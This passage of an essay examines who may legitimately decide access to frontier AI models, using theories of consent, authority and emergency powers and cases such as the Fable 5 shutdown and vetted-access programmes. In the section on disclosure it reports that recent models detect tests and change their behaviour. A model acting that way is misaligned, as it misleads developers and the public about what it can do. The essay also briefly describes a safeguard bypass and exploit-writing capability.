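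A restriction is harder to classify. The Commerce Department addressed its June directive to Anthropic and did not order a French accountant to do anything, so on a strict reading only the company was subject to it. A defender of the principle could reply that officials also subject people to a rule when they use the force of law to keep them out, as border guards do. On that reading, the accountant should have had a say in the directive, although she would still have none in a release that endangered her.

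In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) set out the most credible version of the all-subjected principle and conclude that it still has serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it anyway, because being subject to a law is one way of being affected by it. Their suggestion is persuasive for release decisions, where the worst harms can fall on people to whom no rule applies.

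### Why everyone on earth might qualify

The all-affected principle has the opposite fault, because it is hard to limit whom it includes. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended it in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, and restated it in *Democratically Binding* (2011).

It is hard to give affected people a say in whether to release a model, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Withholding the model affects, for example, hospitals that could have used it to repair their software, while publishing the weights affects the victims of criminals who download them. Nobody can list all the affected people until someone has made the decision, and by then it is too late for them to vote on it.

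Who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who decides. Goodin avoids this circle by including everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. For a frontier model, the agenda could include selling it only to banks, giving it to one army, publishing it or deleting it. Almost everyone would be affected by at least one item on such a list. Goodin accepts the result, a single worldwide electorate entitled to vote on everything.

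He argues that including too many people does no harm, because if people vote according to their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and not change the result. It is doubtful that people would vote this way on AI releases. Someone barely affected by a release might still vote against it out of dislike for the company or the United States.

Even a worldwide electorate would leave out people not yet born. Goodin suggests that guardians could represent them, as parents represent their children, at least in the near future. Such representation matters most for open weights, because copies may still be in use long after everyone who approved their publication has died.

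*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it defeats the principle's original purpose. Theorists wanted the principle to draw boundaries between groups of voters, and it cannot do that if it includes everyone.

Weighting votes by people's stakes might restore some distinctions. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö notes that such weighting seems to suit democracy best if democracy's purpose is to add up interests. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) discuss how the weights might work. A hospital full of outdated equipment would then count for more than a household with one new laptop. But someone would have to estimate the stakes, and the developer would have great influence over the weights because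 it knows most about what its model can do.

The all-affected principle works better as a test of whose interests a decider has ignored than as a way to decide who votes. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* takes a similar view, treating the principle as an account of how far democracy should reach rather than a theory of political organisation. This leaves open what institutions should do when no electorate matches the people they affect.

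### A standard for institutions without an electorate

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes rules that affect nearly everyone, but no world electorate can vote its officials out. International bodies have faced this problem for decades. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard for judging whether such bodies have the right to rule.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that the agreement of states is enough to make a global institution legitimate. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimate authority to pass on. Weak states often have little choice about joining bodies such as the WTO, because staying out would cost them too much. Even democracies tend to neglect foreigners, since they answer to their own voters. But Buchanan and Keohane also reject global democracy as a requirement, because the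 world has no political structure that could support it and no public that habitually debates common problems.

Buchanan and Keohane argue for a standard less demanding than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support. The table adapts the parts of this standard to AI. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies that states create, so applying their standard to a company extends it beyond its original scope. It is still useful here because the problem of power over people who have no vote is similar.

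| Requirement | What it would ask of a developer | What it would ask of a national government |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democratic states | Give democratic governments abroad a real chance to object | Seek the agreement of other democracies before restricting their citizens' access |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Do not persist in violating basic human rights, such as physical security | The same, for foreigners as well as citizens |
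| Comparative benefit | Do the job about as well as any feasible alternative decider | Do better than leaving the decision to developers |
| Integrity | Follow its own published safety framework | Use its powers for the purposes it states |
| Openness to outside challenge | Publish reasons and evidence, and let outsiders dispute to whom it should answer | Publish the rules, and explain major decisions to people abroad as well |

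Buchanan and Keohane do not treat every item as necessary. An institution's claim grows stronger as it satisfies more of the middle three, and more fully. They would tolerate a serious defect if the alternatives were worse and the institution was able and willing to correct it.

Their most distinctive requirement is that outsiders be able to question who holds an institution to account, as well as whether it kept its promises. They argue that accountability can entrench unfairness if an institution answers to the wrong people. The World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donors, which did little for poor people living with its policies. Similarly, Anthropic could answer fully to the large companies in Project Glasswing without considering a small clinic that was never a partner.

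Affected people also need information, which insiders have good reason to withhold. Buchanan and Keohane compare the public to someone buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it, the buyer can reasonably suspect a fault without knowing what it is. Similarly, if an institution persistently refuses to give outsiders the information they need to judge it, they can reasonably presume that it is illegitimate.

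By this test, the White House did worse than the developers in 2026, because it kept its framework secret while OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs and many of their test results. The presumption can be rebutted, and the framework may contain real secrets, but officials have given outsiders little evidence to rebut it. The developers do less well on integrity, since it is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own framework in August, when it paused only part of its work on Astra. Neither developers nor officials gave foreign governments a clear right to object.

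Publishing test results will help less if the models distort them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts frontier models with the sentencing software used in American courts. That software is opaque mainly because its maker keeps it secret, so forced disclosure would solve much of the problem. Recent frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which misleads the developer as well as the public.

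Rost rated six approaches to governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and developers' voluntary commitments. Legitimacy and "non-domination" came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system. Rost tests non-domination by asking whether affected people can effectively challenge decisions. Rost made all the ratings alone and calls the patterns hypotheses, so they are weak evidence. The point about misleading tests does not depend on the ratings, and it is a reason to let outsiders run their own tests as well as read the developer's results.

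### Whether buying is voice enough

Defenders of the developers can argue that people already have a say, because they can refuse to buy. On this view, a company that sets unreasonable terms will lose customers to a rival, so hearings and votes are unnecessary. This is a good answer for many products. If a model only writes advertising copy, the people it affects most are its customers, who can stop using it.

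Lazar gives two reasons why it is not enough for users to agree to a company's terms. People who share their data with a platform also reveal things about others who agreed to nothing, and nobody can consent to that on someone else's behalf. Consent also counts for little when people cannot reasonably refuse, as when refusing would mean leaving the digital world altogether.

The problem of harm to third parties is much more serious for a model that can break into software. A bank that refuses to buy the model is no safer from criminals who do buy it. A researcher who has been denied access can't put pressure on the developer by declining to buy. Buyers who spend the most also have the most influence, so a large software company can bargain over its access while a rural clinic with weaker defences cannot.

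### Whether an impossible vote defeats the claim

A worldwide vote on each release is not feasible. Goodin concedes that a global democracy may be politically impossible, that language would be a barrier, and that it might be undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers. A critic could conclude that affected people have no claim to a say, since no one can be obliged to provide something impossible.

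Affected people can have a say without a vote. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers objections before adopting it. A developer could publish its proposed criteria for vetted access and consider comments from any country. It could not consult the world during an emergency, but it could settle in advance who gets access first and what would justify an exception. Foreign governments and patients' groups could comment on behalf of people who will never read a safety framework.

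A more troubling objection is that this kind of say may be too weak. People who send in comments cannot remove the developer or make it change its decision. Lazar distinguishes being heard from authorising someone to govern. Buchanan and Keohane would accept less than authorisation, because they think valuable institutions cannot be put off until there is a global democracy. Their view is more practical for decisions that cross borders, but it is a weak justification within a democracy, where a legislature could authorise the decision-maker and has not done so.

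Across borders, the arrangement would serve some people much better than others. A democratic Kenyan government can object on behalf of the bank in Nairobi. People under a dictatorship have no government with a good claim to speak for them, and their rulers may want the model for surveillance. People in that position would depend mainly on journalists and campaigners abroad, whom they did not choose either.

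## The objections of those who bear the costs of restriction

Restrictions also leave some people and companies worse off, and many of them have objected publicly since April 2026. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may lack a tool that would find the program's flaws. A company that had begun to use Fable 5 lost a service it was paying for.

### Software maintainers and defenders

Raffi Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to search the Firefox browser for flaws. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, he said he was grateful for that access but did not want it limited to "the rarefied few".

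Krikorian points out that much of the internet's software is open source, and that a handful of volunteers often maintain a program that millions of machines run. The program cURL, which fetches web pages, is on nearly every desktop computer and on his son's PlayStation. Only two people maintained OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic, when the serious Heartbleed flaw was discovered in it. This arrangement worked tolerably well while finding flaws was slow and expensive. AI has now made it cheap, so Krikorian thinks the volunteers need the same tools as their attackers, even when a project has only one maintainer.

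The partners' results show what those without access were missing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in roughly a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these and another 1,600 less serious flaws.

After the June directive, Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, wrote that the Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in a single release. He added that by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the same 271 for Firefox 150, compared with 22 security fixes in Firefox 148 that came from an older Claude model. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the same disclosure figures from Anthropic's site at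 the time. However, about 1,100 of the 1,596 reports had gone to maintainers before any person had checked them, so some may have been false alarms.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. Since the earlier count, the share with a known fix had risen from about 6% to about 12%, but the number of flaws without one had tripled to nearly 4,500.

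Krikorian concludes from figures like these that too few people can sort and fix flaws, and that cutting off foreign users does nothing to help them. Anthropic agrees about the shortage, but it is also a reason not to widen access. Some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly, because a serious one takes two weeks to fix on average. If they cannot keep up now, having thousands more people search their code would add to the backlog, and some of those people would be criminals.

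Who does the searching matters, though. Companies using Claude Security, a tool built on a model already on sale, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually rely on volunteers to work through outside reports. Mozilla was also searching its own code. A maintainer with access to the model may therefore get more done than one who receives a stranger's list of bugs. But Mozilla tells other teams that they may need to set aside all other work, which an unpaid volunteer can't do. Krikorian accepts that access is not enough, and wants every company that relies on open-source code to help pay for the repairs.

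Anthropic's best reply is that in May no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing such a model. That is a good reason not to sell it to everyone, but it hardly justifies excluding the maintainer of cURL, who would add very little risk.

Outsiders also object that they cannot check what the restriction achieved. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in how few of the flaws had been fixed, and complained that Anthropic gave no details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers exploit it, and software firms by convention wait 90 days before publishing. Its dashboard now lists a "hash" for each finding, a code computed from the details that does not reveal them but would stop matching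 if anyone changed them. This lets outsiders check later whether Anthropic changed its findings, but they still cannot judge how serious the unpublished ones are.

The June directive angered a wider group of defenders. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter demanding that the government reverse it. About 100 security professionals signed within three days, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Nearly 150 had signed by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

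His worry is easier to understand given what the bypass involved. According to Anthropic, it was essentially a request that Fable 5 read some code and fix any flaws in it. Defenders make that request every day. But a list of flaws to fix also shows attackers how to break in, so a rule that stops attackers will often stop defenders too.

The signatories wrote that the government had taken away defenders' best models "without any real risk to justify it", because comparable tools existed elsewhere. But if those tools were nearly as good, defenders lost little in the 18 days before the government relented, and if they were much worse, the directive did keep better models from attackers. Krikorian cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, which suggests a small gap. He also names two Chinese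 models that came out around the same time, though he does not claim that they equal Mythos. The defenders' strongest argument is that attackers can switch models more easily than they can, since a criminal can download an unfamiliar Chinese model the same evening while a hospital needs time to approve it.

Krikorian also claims that openness has consistently favoured defenders, because there are more of them and they coordinate better. But engineers at Mozilla, his own organisation, wrote that attackers have had the advantage until now, since they need only one flaw while defenders must guard against all of them. The engineers expect that advantage to end as flaws become easier to find, because a program contains a finite number of them. They may be right, but only if maintainers can fix flaws as fast as others find them.

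### Users and governments abroad

The June directive used nationality as the test of who was dangerous. It shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company already trusted with its work, but under its terms an American criminal could have kept his account. Greenberg Traurig warned that both developers and customers might need to assess the nationality of AI users. An American bank might then have to check its employees' nationality before letting them use a model.

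Foreign governments worried more about what the directive implied for the future. Fortune (2026), in an article sympathetic to open source, reported that the suspension had unnerved governments and companies around the world because one government had cut off technology that others were using. Companies can be heavily exposed to such a cutoff. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries, according to Anthropic. The June directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, but the process officials used to issue it would not have prevented a broader one.

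The US government has insisted on protection against this risk for itself. Krikorian quotes a national security memorandum under which no company should be able, without federal approval, to "disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. The US government has given foreign hospitals and ministries no such assurance.

Some countries have responded by looking for models that nobody can switch off. Canada's national AI strategy gives priority to open-source AI, and Fortune reports that the European Union has moved in the same direction. A government that downloads a model's weights can keep using them whatever the US government decides. However, it will not get the abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI reserve for approved users, at least until an open model matches them. It may also exchange dependence on American companies for dependence on Chinese ones, which publish many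 of the best open models.

People outside the rich countries had already objected to the companies' own restrictions. In April, the Pakistan-based Digital Rights Foundation asked in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) who defines a "legitimate" user of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model, and how researchers outside Western institutions would get fair treatment. The piece is short and attributes the concerns to unnamed experts, so it is weak evidence of how Pakistani scientists feel. OpenAI has since answered part of the complaint by accepting applications from other countries, but it still decides who counts as legitimate.

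Defenders of the restrictions can reply that states have always kept dangerous technology from foreigners, and that people abroad still receive the fixes to shared software. But a bank in Karachi also uses programs its own staff wrote, and nobody outside the bank will search those for flaws. Anthropic said in May that it would work with the United States and allied governments to add more partners, which offers little to a country that is not an ally.

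Giving more governments access would not settle the matter either. A national cybersecurity agency may be the best defender a country has, but in some countries it also spies on the opposition. A developer that gives such an agency access helps to protect the country's hospitals but may endanger its journalists. Refusing access may keep the journalists safer but leaves the hospitals less protected. An American company has no obvious standing to make that choice for another country's citizens.

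### Scientists and vetted access

Biologists and security researchers often ask questions that would worry a stranger, such as how a virus evades the immune system or whether a piece of code would let an intruder in. Safeguards that block such questions for the public also block them for people who need the answers for their work. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

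Developers have set up vetted-access programmes to help these users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals work without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to biologists, who can use it to analyse genetic data, plan experiments and look for drug targets.

Scientists without access may be missing a good deal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The test used unpublished RNA sequences so that the model could not have seen the answers. The best of the model's ten attempts beat more than 95% of human experts at predicting what the sequences do, and about 84% at designing new ones. Both companies had an interest in a good result, and counting only the best of ten attempts overstates how well the model usually performs. According to Axios' *OpenAI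 launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), no drug discovered entirely by AI had yet passed the final stage of clinical trials. Excluded scientists lose speed in early research, but it is uncertain how many treatments that speed would produce.

OpenAI's *Request access* form for the preview sets three requirements. The last column of the table is an inference about who would find each one hardest to meet.

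| Requirement | What an organisation has to show | Who may struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial use | Legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as better medicine or biodefence | Scientists doing basic research with no obvious application |
| Governance and safety oversight | Ways to report misconduct, controls on misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety | Small laboratories and independent scientists |
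| Controlled access and security | Access only for people with an approved need, prompt removal of others, and protection against stolen accounts | Universities with shared computers and many visitors |

Applicants also had to pass a government identity check.

These requirements have a sensible purpose, since an approved organisation's most dangerous user may be one of its own employees, and a laboratory cannot withdraw access without knowing who has it. But they favour large institutions. OpenAI's early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, and it works with the consultants McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain to help organisations adopt the model. A scientist tracking cholera in a provincial hospital would easily meet the first requirement but might fail the other two because the hospital has no compliance office.

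Access still depends partly on location. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that a laboratory at an American university can apply through a special academic plan, while one in Lahore or Lisbon needs an organisation with an Enterprise or Business agreement to apply on its behalf. Approved customers may not build the model into products for others, so a small company could not offer clinics a product based on it. Organisations approved only for the lower of two access tiers get an older model and are monitored more closely.

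An applicant who wants to question a refusal can follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact customer support. OpenAI does not publish how many applicants it has turned down, so outsiders cannot tell whether the programme wrongly excludes a few scientists or many.

In OpenAI's defence, not all scientists want looser rules. Axios reported that more than 100, from several countries, had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI. OpenAI also gives everyone a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. This helps with routine work, but not with questions the ordinary models refuse to answer.

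The security requirements could stay in place without each laboratory having to meet them alone. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by Asawa and Gonzalez, calls for public-interest institutions that give trusted researchers secure access to models. A university or health ministry could run such a facility, and the cholera researcher could use it without a compliance office of her own. The essay's main complaint about current arrangements would still apply if the developer could decide whom the facility admitted.

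### Open weights and the burden of proof

Supporters of open weights want the burden of proof to fall on those who would restrict them. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that a government should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Anyone seeking a restriction would also have to show that the evidence is strong enough, and a frightening estimate based mostly on guesswork would not meet that standard.

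The commentary gives several reasons for putting the burden there. People who have a model's weights can inspect it for hidden faults, adapt it to a local language or a medical speciality, and run it without sending patients' records to the developer. By August 2025 developers had shared about 160,000 adapted versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. The author warns that if the best models stay closed, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a few companies, which the subheading calls "a new form of digital feudalism".

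Under this argument, governments may still restrict technology whose only plausible use is a crime, and could require developers to get outside evaluations and record their reasons before a release. Other people can also reduce the risk, for example by repairing software or controlling the ingredients of weapons.

The case for openness relied partly on the claim, made in AI Frontiers in August 2025, that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That claim is now harder to defend. Eight months later, Mythos Preview was finding thousands of serious flaws. It found one in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website, and it wrote the code to exploit it. For hacking, at least, there is now evidence that could justify keeping some weights private. This doesn't undermine the proposed standard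 of evidence, because a standard is useful only if some evidence could meet it.

It is harder to settle how confident officials should be of harm before they restrict a release. The AI Frontiers commentary points out that nobody limits speech, groceries or electricity without specific proof of harm. But a company must show that a drug is safe before selling it. Open weights resemble medicines in one respect, but a regulator can take a drug off the shelves and cannot recall copied weights. If officials must wait for confident evidence of harm in the real world, they may get it only after the release that caused the harm. Evidence from tests before publication avoids this problem, so the commentary's case depends on its proposal for outside evaluations.

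A more practical objection is that restrictions don't stop the people they are aimed at. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, argues that a developer's power to cut off users comes from its contract with them, so it applies only to the developer's own customers. Criminals can use other models. Most of the companies that publish the strongest open models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are beyond the reach of American law, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

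Krikorian is right that Washington cannot recall a Chinese model. But we can learn little from the two million existing models about the danger of a new one that is better at hacking than all of them. His argument is strong when an open model can already do what the restricted one does, and it weakens as the restricted model becomes more capable than the open ones.

### Customers whose service stopped

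When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, it said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. On the newsletter page for *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian wrote that American companies had discovered "they'd been renting permission all along".

These customers have a different complaint from people who never had access. They had chosen a product, paid for it and perhaps turned down a rival, and then lost it with no warning and no explanation they could check. The practical loss in June was smaller than the headlines suggested. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and they could return to the older Claude models they had used the week before. A company that had spent a year building a medical service around a model would suffer much more from the same order.

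The government's best reply is that all recalls are inconvenient. Nobody asks drivers for permission before recalling a car with faulty brakes, and warning customers would also have warned anyone planning to use the bypass. But a carmaker tells its customers what the fault is and how it will fix it. Anthropic told users of Fable 5 that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a minor problem, while David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix it. These statements can both be true, although Krikorian thinks they cannot, because a company might decline to fix something that it considers minor and has seen little evidence of. Customers could not find out which account to believe or how long they would have to wait.

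Krikorian would not abolish the power to switch off a model, but he argues that this power needed governing, rather than the model itself. He wants a threshold that officials state in advance, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check.

Customers can partly protect themselves. Krikorian advises them to keep an open model ready as a backup and to store their data in a portable form. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one, and the backup will not help with tasks that only the restricted model can do.

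### Wider use and wider control

Many of these objectors want more people to be able to use powerful AI, a goal that developers often call democratic. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) shows that the word covers four aims: letting more people use AI, letting more people help build it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about it. The paper warns that these aims can conflict and that wider access should not be treated as if it achieved all four. It gives shared decision-making the main role in settling the conflicts.

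Several times in 2026, people gained access to a model without gaining more control over it. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, people all over the world could use it again, but they had no more power than before to prevent another shutdown. If Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to every open-source maintainer, it would satisfy most of Krikorian's complaint about access, but Anthropic would still set the terms and could withdraw the model at any time.

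A parliament might also hold open hearings, listen to hospitals, scientists and software maintainers, and then vote to limit a model to vetted users. More people would then have had a part in the decision, even though fewer would have the model. Someone who was refused access could fairly say that the parliament had chosen badly, but would find it harder to say that a company had imposed the choice on everyone.

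Open weights complicate this picture because they give some control to the people who download them. Krikorian values this highly. He told Hendrix that if very capable AI arrives, he would rather have seven billion such systems, each working for its owner, than seven that belong to companies. But owners control only their own copies. A patient whose hospital is attacked has no control over the attacker's copy, and a single company decided to publish the weights. A developer that publishes a model therefore also makes a choice for other people, including many who will never own a computer powerful enough to run it.

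The maintainer of cURL can have a good claim to use the model because of what he could repair with it and how little danger he would add. That does not give him a claim to decide who else may use it. A patient who has no use for the model would have as much right as he does to a say in the rules.

### Whether restriction pays

Some critics doubt that safety is the real reason for the restrictions. The programmer Ronacher writes that Anthropic has "every financial incentive" to limit what people do with Mythos and Fable, and that it presents those limits as matters of safety and national security. He especially objects that the company trained its models on public works but stops open-source developers from "distilling" those models, which means training new models on their answers. He allows that some restrictions may be defensible.

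Companies that sell closed models would lose a lot of money if customers moved to open ones. According to Krikorian, Mozilla's research found that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. He notes that the loudest warnings about safety came at about the time models became cheap, though he does not think this proves a conspiracy. Asawa and Gonzalez argue more carefully that the companies have to be the ones to raise the dangers because they know most about them, but that the same warnings can support rules that keep competitors out.

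A commercial incentive to restrict a model doesn't prove that a company acted on it. To show that it did, critics would need to find a restriction that helps the business but does little for safety. They could look at bans on distillation, which means training another model to copy a model's abilities from its outputs. Copying a model's hacking skills could produce a version without the safeguards, so banning that protects the public as well as the company. Copying its ability to translate recipes poses no such danger. If a company bans both equally, safety cannot be the whole explanation, unless the company has no practical way to tell one kind of copying from the other.

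Admissions to vetted programmes would provide further evidence. A company concerned about safety would favour applicants who maintain important software or have weak defences, even if they spend little. If a company mostly accepts its biggest customers and refuses similar applicants who buy less, that would support the critics. Outsiders would need lists of who applied and who got in to make this comparison. Emails and minutes from the time of a decision would be better evidence, because they would show whether executives discussed attackers or market share.

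The public evidence so far fits both explanations. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale for two months, which must have cost it revenue. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, a policy that its June statement says has hurt it with customers. A company that only wanted to sell as much as possible would probably have done neither. But the first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which are valuable customers as well as important defenders.

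A company can also profit from a justified restriction. Pharmacists earn money from the rule that only they may dispense certain drugs, but the rule still makes patients safer. A company's commercial motive matters most when it is the only source of evidence about the danger, because then nobody else can tell whether it has exaggerated.

The campaigners for openness have commercial interests of their own. In July, 35 companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models too heavily, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicised it. Nvidia sells chips that run both open and closed models, so it gains when more organisations run their own models. Mozilla also signed, and Krikorian admits that it does not always agree with the other signatories. Both the campaigners' claim that openness makes software safer and Anthropic's claim that restriction makes it safer need independent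 evidence.

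## Can expertise, urgency or good results replace consent?

A developer or government that decides who may use a model almost never has the consent of everyone affected. That alone doesn't make the decision illegitimate, because most people never consented to their own government's rule either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that if authority required each person's consent, perhaps no state would have it. Without consent, a developer or government may claim instead that it knows best, that there is no time to ask, or that its decision leaves people better off.

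Silence is a poor substitute for consent. A developer might publish its access rules, wait a month and treat the lack of objections as agreement. Silence can count as agreement at a board meeting, when the chair proposes a date and nobody objects. But the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who comes in and makes the same proposal. The board's silence would not be consent, because he had no standing to ask. Likewise, a bank in Nairobi that ignores an American company's blog post about its access rules has not agreed to them.

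### Knowing best

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how knowledge can support authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that an authority must serve the people it directs. It does so if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by using their own judgement. Its instructions then replace their own weighing of those reasons. Raz adds that acting correctly must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself, so being a good judge of character does not give someone authority over whom you marry.

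Suppose Anthropic tells a hospital which program to repair first. The hospital already has reason to protect its patients, and Anthropic knows which flaws its model can exploit. If the hospital protects its patients better by following the instruction, that counts in favour of Anthropic's authority over the order of repairs.

Good results do not give a decision-maker legitimate authority if they come from a lucky guess. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, imagines a flight attendant who panics in an emergency and yells random instructions that happen to get everyone out. He has no legitimate authority because he doesn't know what he is doing. A developer that restricts a model on a hunch also lacks legitimate authority, even if the hunch proves right.

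Raz's test also requires that an instruction help the person who has to follow it. A rule that keeps the maintainer of cURL from using Mythos Preview does not help him repair his program. Anthropic could reply that he also has reason not to endanger others, and that the rule helps him act on that reason. This reply is strong against an applicant who cannot keep a password safe, but weak against a careful maintainer. Patients harmed by a careless release receive no instruction, so the test cannot justify exposing them to the risk.

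In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) makes a more general objection to what he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Estlund requires political authority to have a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, rather than everyone's actual consent. This excludes people who are, for example, crazy or vicious, so a criminal's wish to steal with Fable 5 carries no weight. But a point of view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund argues that even if the pope knows God's will, it does not follow that anyone may use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. Similarly, a researcher may distrust OpenAI's safety tests because the company profits from passing them. Her doubt is reasonable even if she is wrong about the tests,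 so OpenAI cannot base its authority over her on its expertise alone.

In a 2006 debate on the website Cato Unbound, Estlund had used the same argument against giving economists more votes. His opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

This reply has little force against Estlund, who doesn't think that numbers, or even fairness, are enough. A coin toss between releasing a model and withholding it would be fair, but few people would accept it. Estlund bases his account on the jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make a trial more reliable than guessing. Nobody has to accept that some class of citizens is wiser than the rest. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a developer's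 engineers could testify about what a model can do, but they would not decide whether to release it.

According to Peter, Raz conceded part of the point in 2010, accepting that expertise alone does not create authority and must combine with something else, such as a need for coordination. Drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use, and once someone sets one, they have good reason to follow it. Repairs to shared software can pose a similar problem. If one company publishes a fix a week before the others, attackers can learn of the flaw while the other companies' customers are still exposed. Someone has to set a common date, and the developer whose model found the flaw is well placed to do it. This gives the developer a better claim to set the date than to choose who gets the model.

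Peter thinks that expertise can support authority in cases like the driving rule, and that a decision-maker who disregards available expertise loses legitimacy. But she argues that in politics expertise "tends to run out rather quickly". When people have good grounds to contest experts' claims, a decision-maker needs another basis for its authority, and she proposes accountability. Release decisions reach that point early. Engineers can estimate how many flaws a model will find, but they can't determine by testing how many attacks on foreign clinics would be acceptable in exchange for protecting domestic banks.

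### Having no time

An emergency can excuse a decision-maker for acting before consulting anyone, and this may be the best defence of how officials issued the June directive. But an emergency excuses skipping a step only while there is no time to take it. Officials who cannot hold a hearing on Friday night can usually give their reasons by Monday and hear the company within a week or two. A bypass may stay dangerous for longer than that, perhaps for 90 days, so a longer restriction may still be right. After the first week or two, though, officials need to justify it in the ordinary way.

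In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that necessity never gives a state the authority to break the principles that normally limit its power. Her subject is state secrecy, but much of her argument applies to emergency powers in general. Defenders of such powers often say that people's right to hold officials to account gives way once a danger passes some threshold. She objects that officials can argue for lowering the threshold each time an unforeseen threat appears. British ministers, for example, may block the release of Cabinet minutes in "exceptional circumstances", and the Information Commissioner warned that the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional.

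The objection is especially serious for AI because officials could end up using emergency powers for routine releases. Developers keep producing more capable models, so officials can call almost any new frontier model unprecedented. Defining the emergency by a fixed ability, such as "Mythos-like" hacking, would not help for long, because ordinary models may soon have that ability too.

Legislators could write the limits into law in advance, but Mokrosinska doubts that this would work. She cites a thought experiment by the legal scholar Mark Tushnet in which legislators list every emergency that would justify suspending the law, and then a crisis occurs that is not on the list. The government could claim that this crisis justifies suspending the list as well.

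Legal limits can't stop a government that is determined to ignore them, but some can be written without predicting the emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would end after 45 days, whatever the reason for it, unless it was made final. An official who kept it in force after that would be breaking the rule, and anyone could verify this by checking the dates.

Review after the event matters because an emergency decision can turn out well without having been justified. Mokrosinska, following the philosopher David Owen, calls an act justified if someone could have given independent reasons for it in advance, and vindicated if those reasons were missing but there is, all things considered, no cause to regret it. If officials unlawfully shut down a model and then discovered that a gang was about to use it against a power grid, most people would be glad that they had acted. But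 success would not retroactively give the officials the right to act, and they couldn't cite it as permission for next time. The political community has to judge whether the act was vindicated, so officials owe it the evidence.

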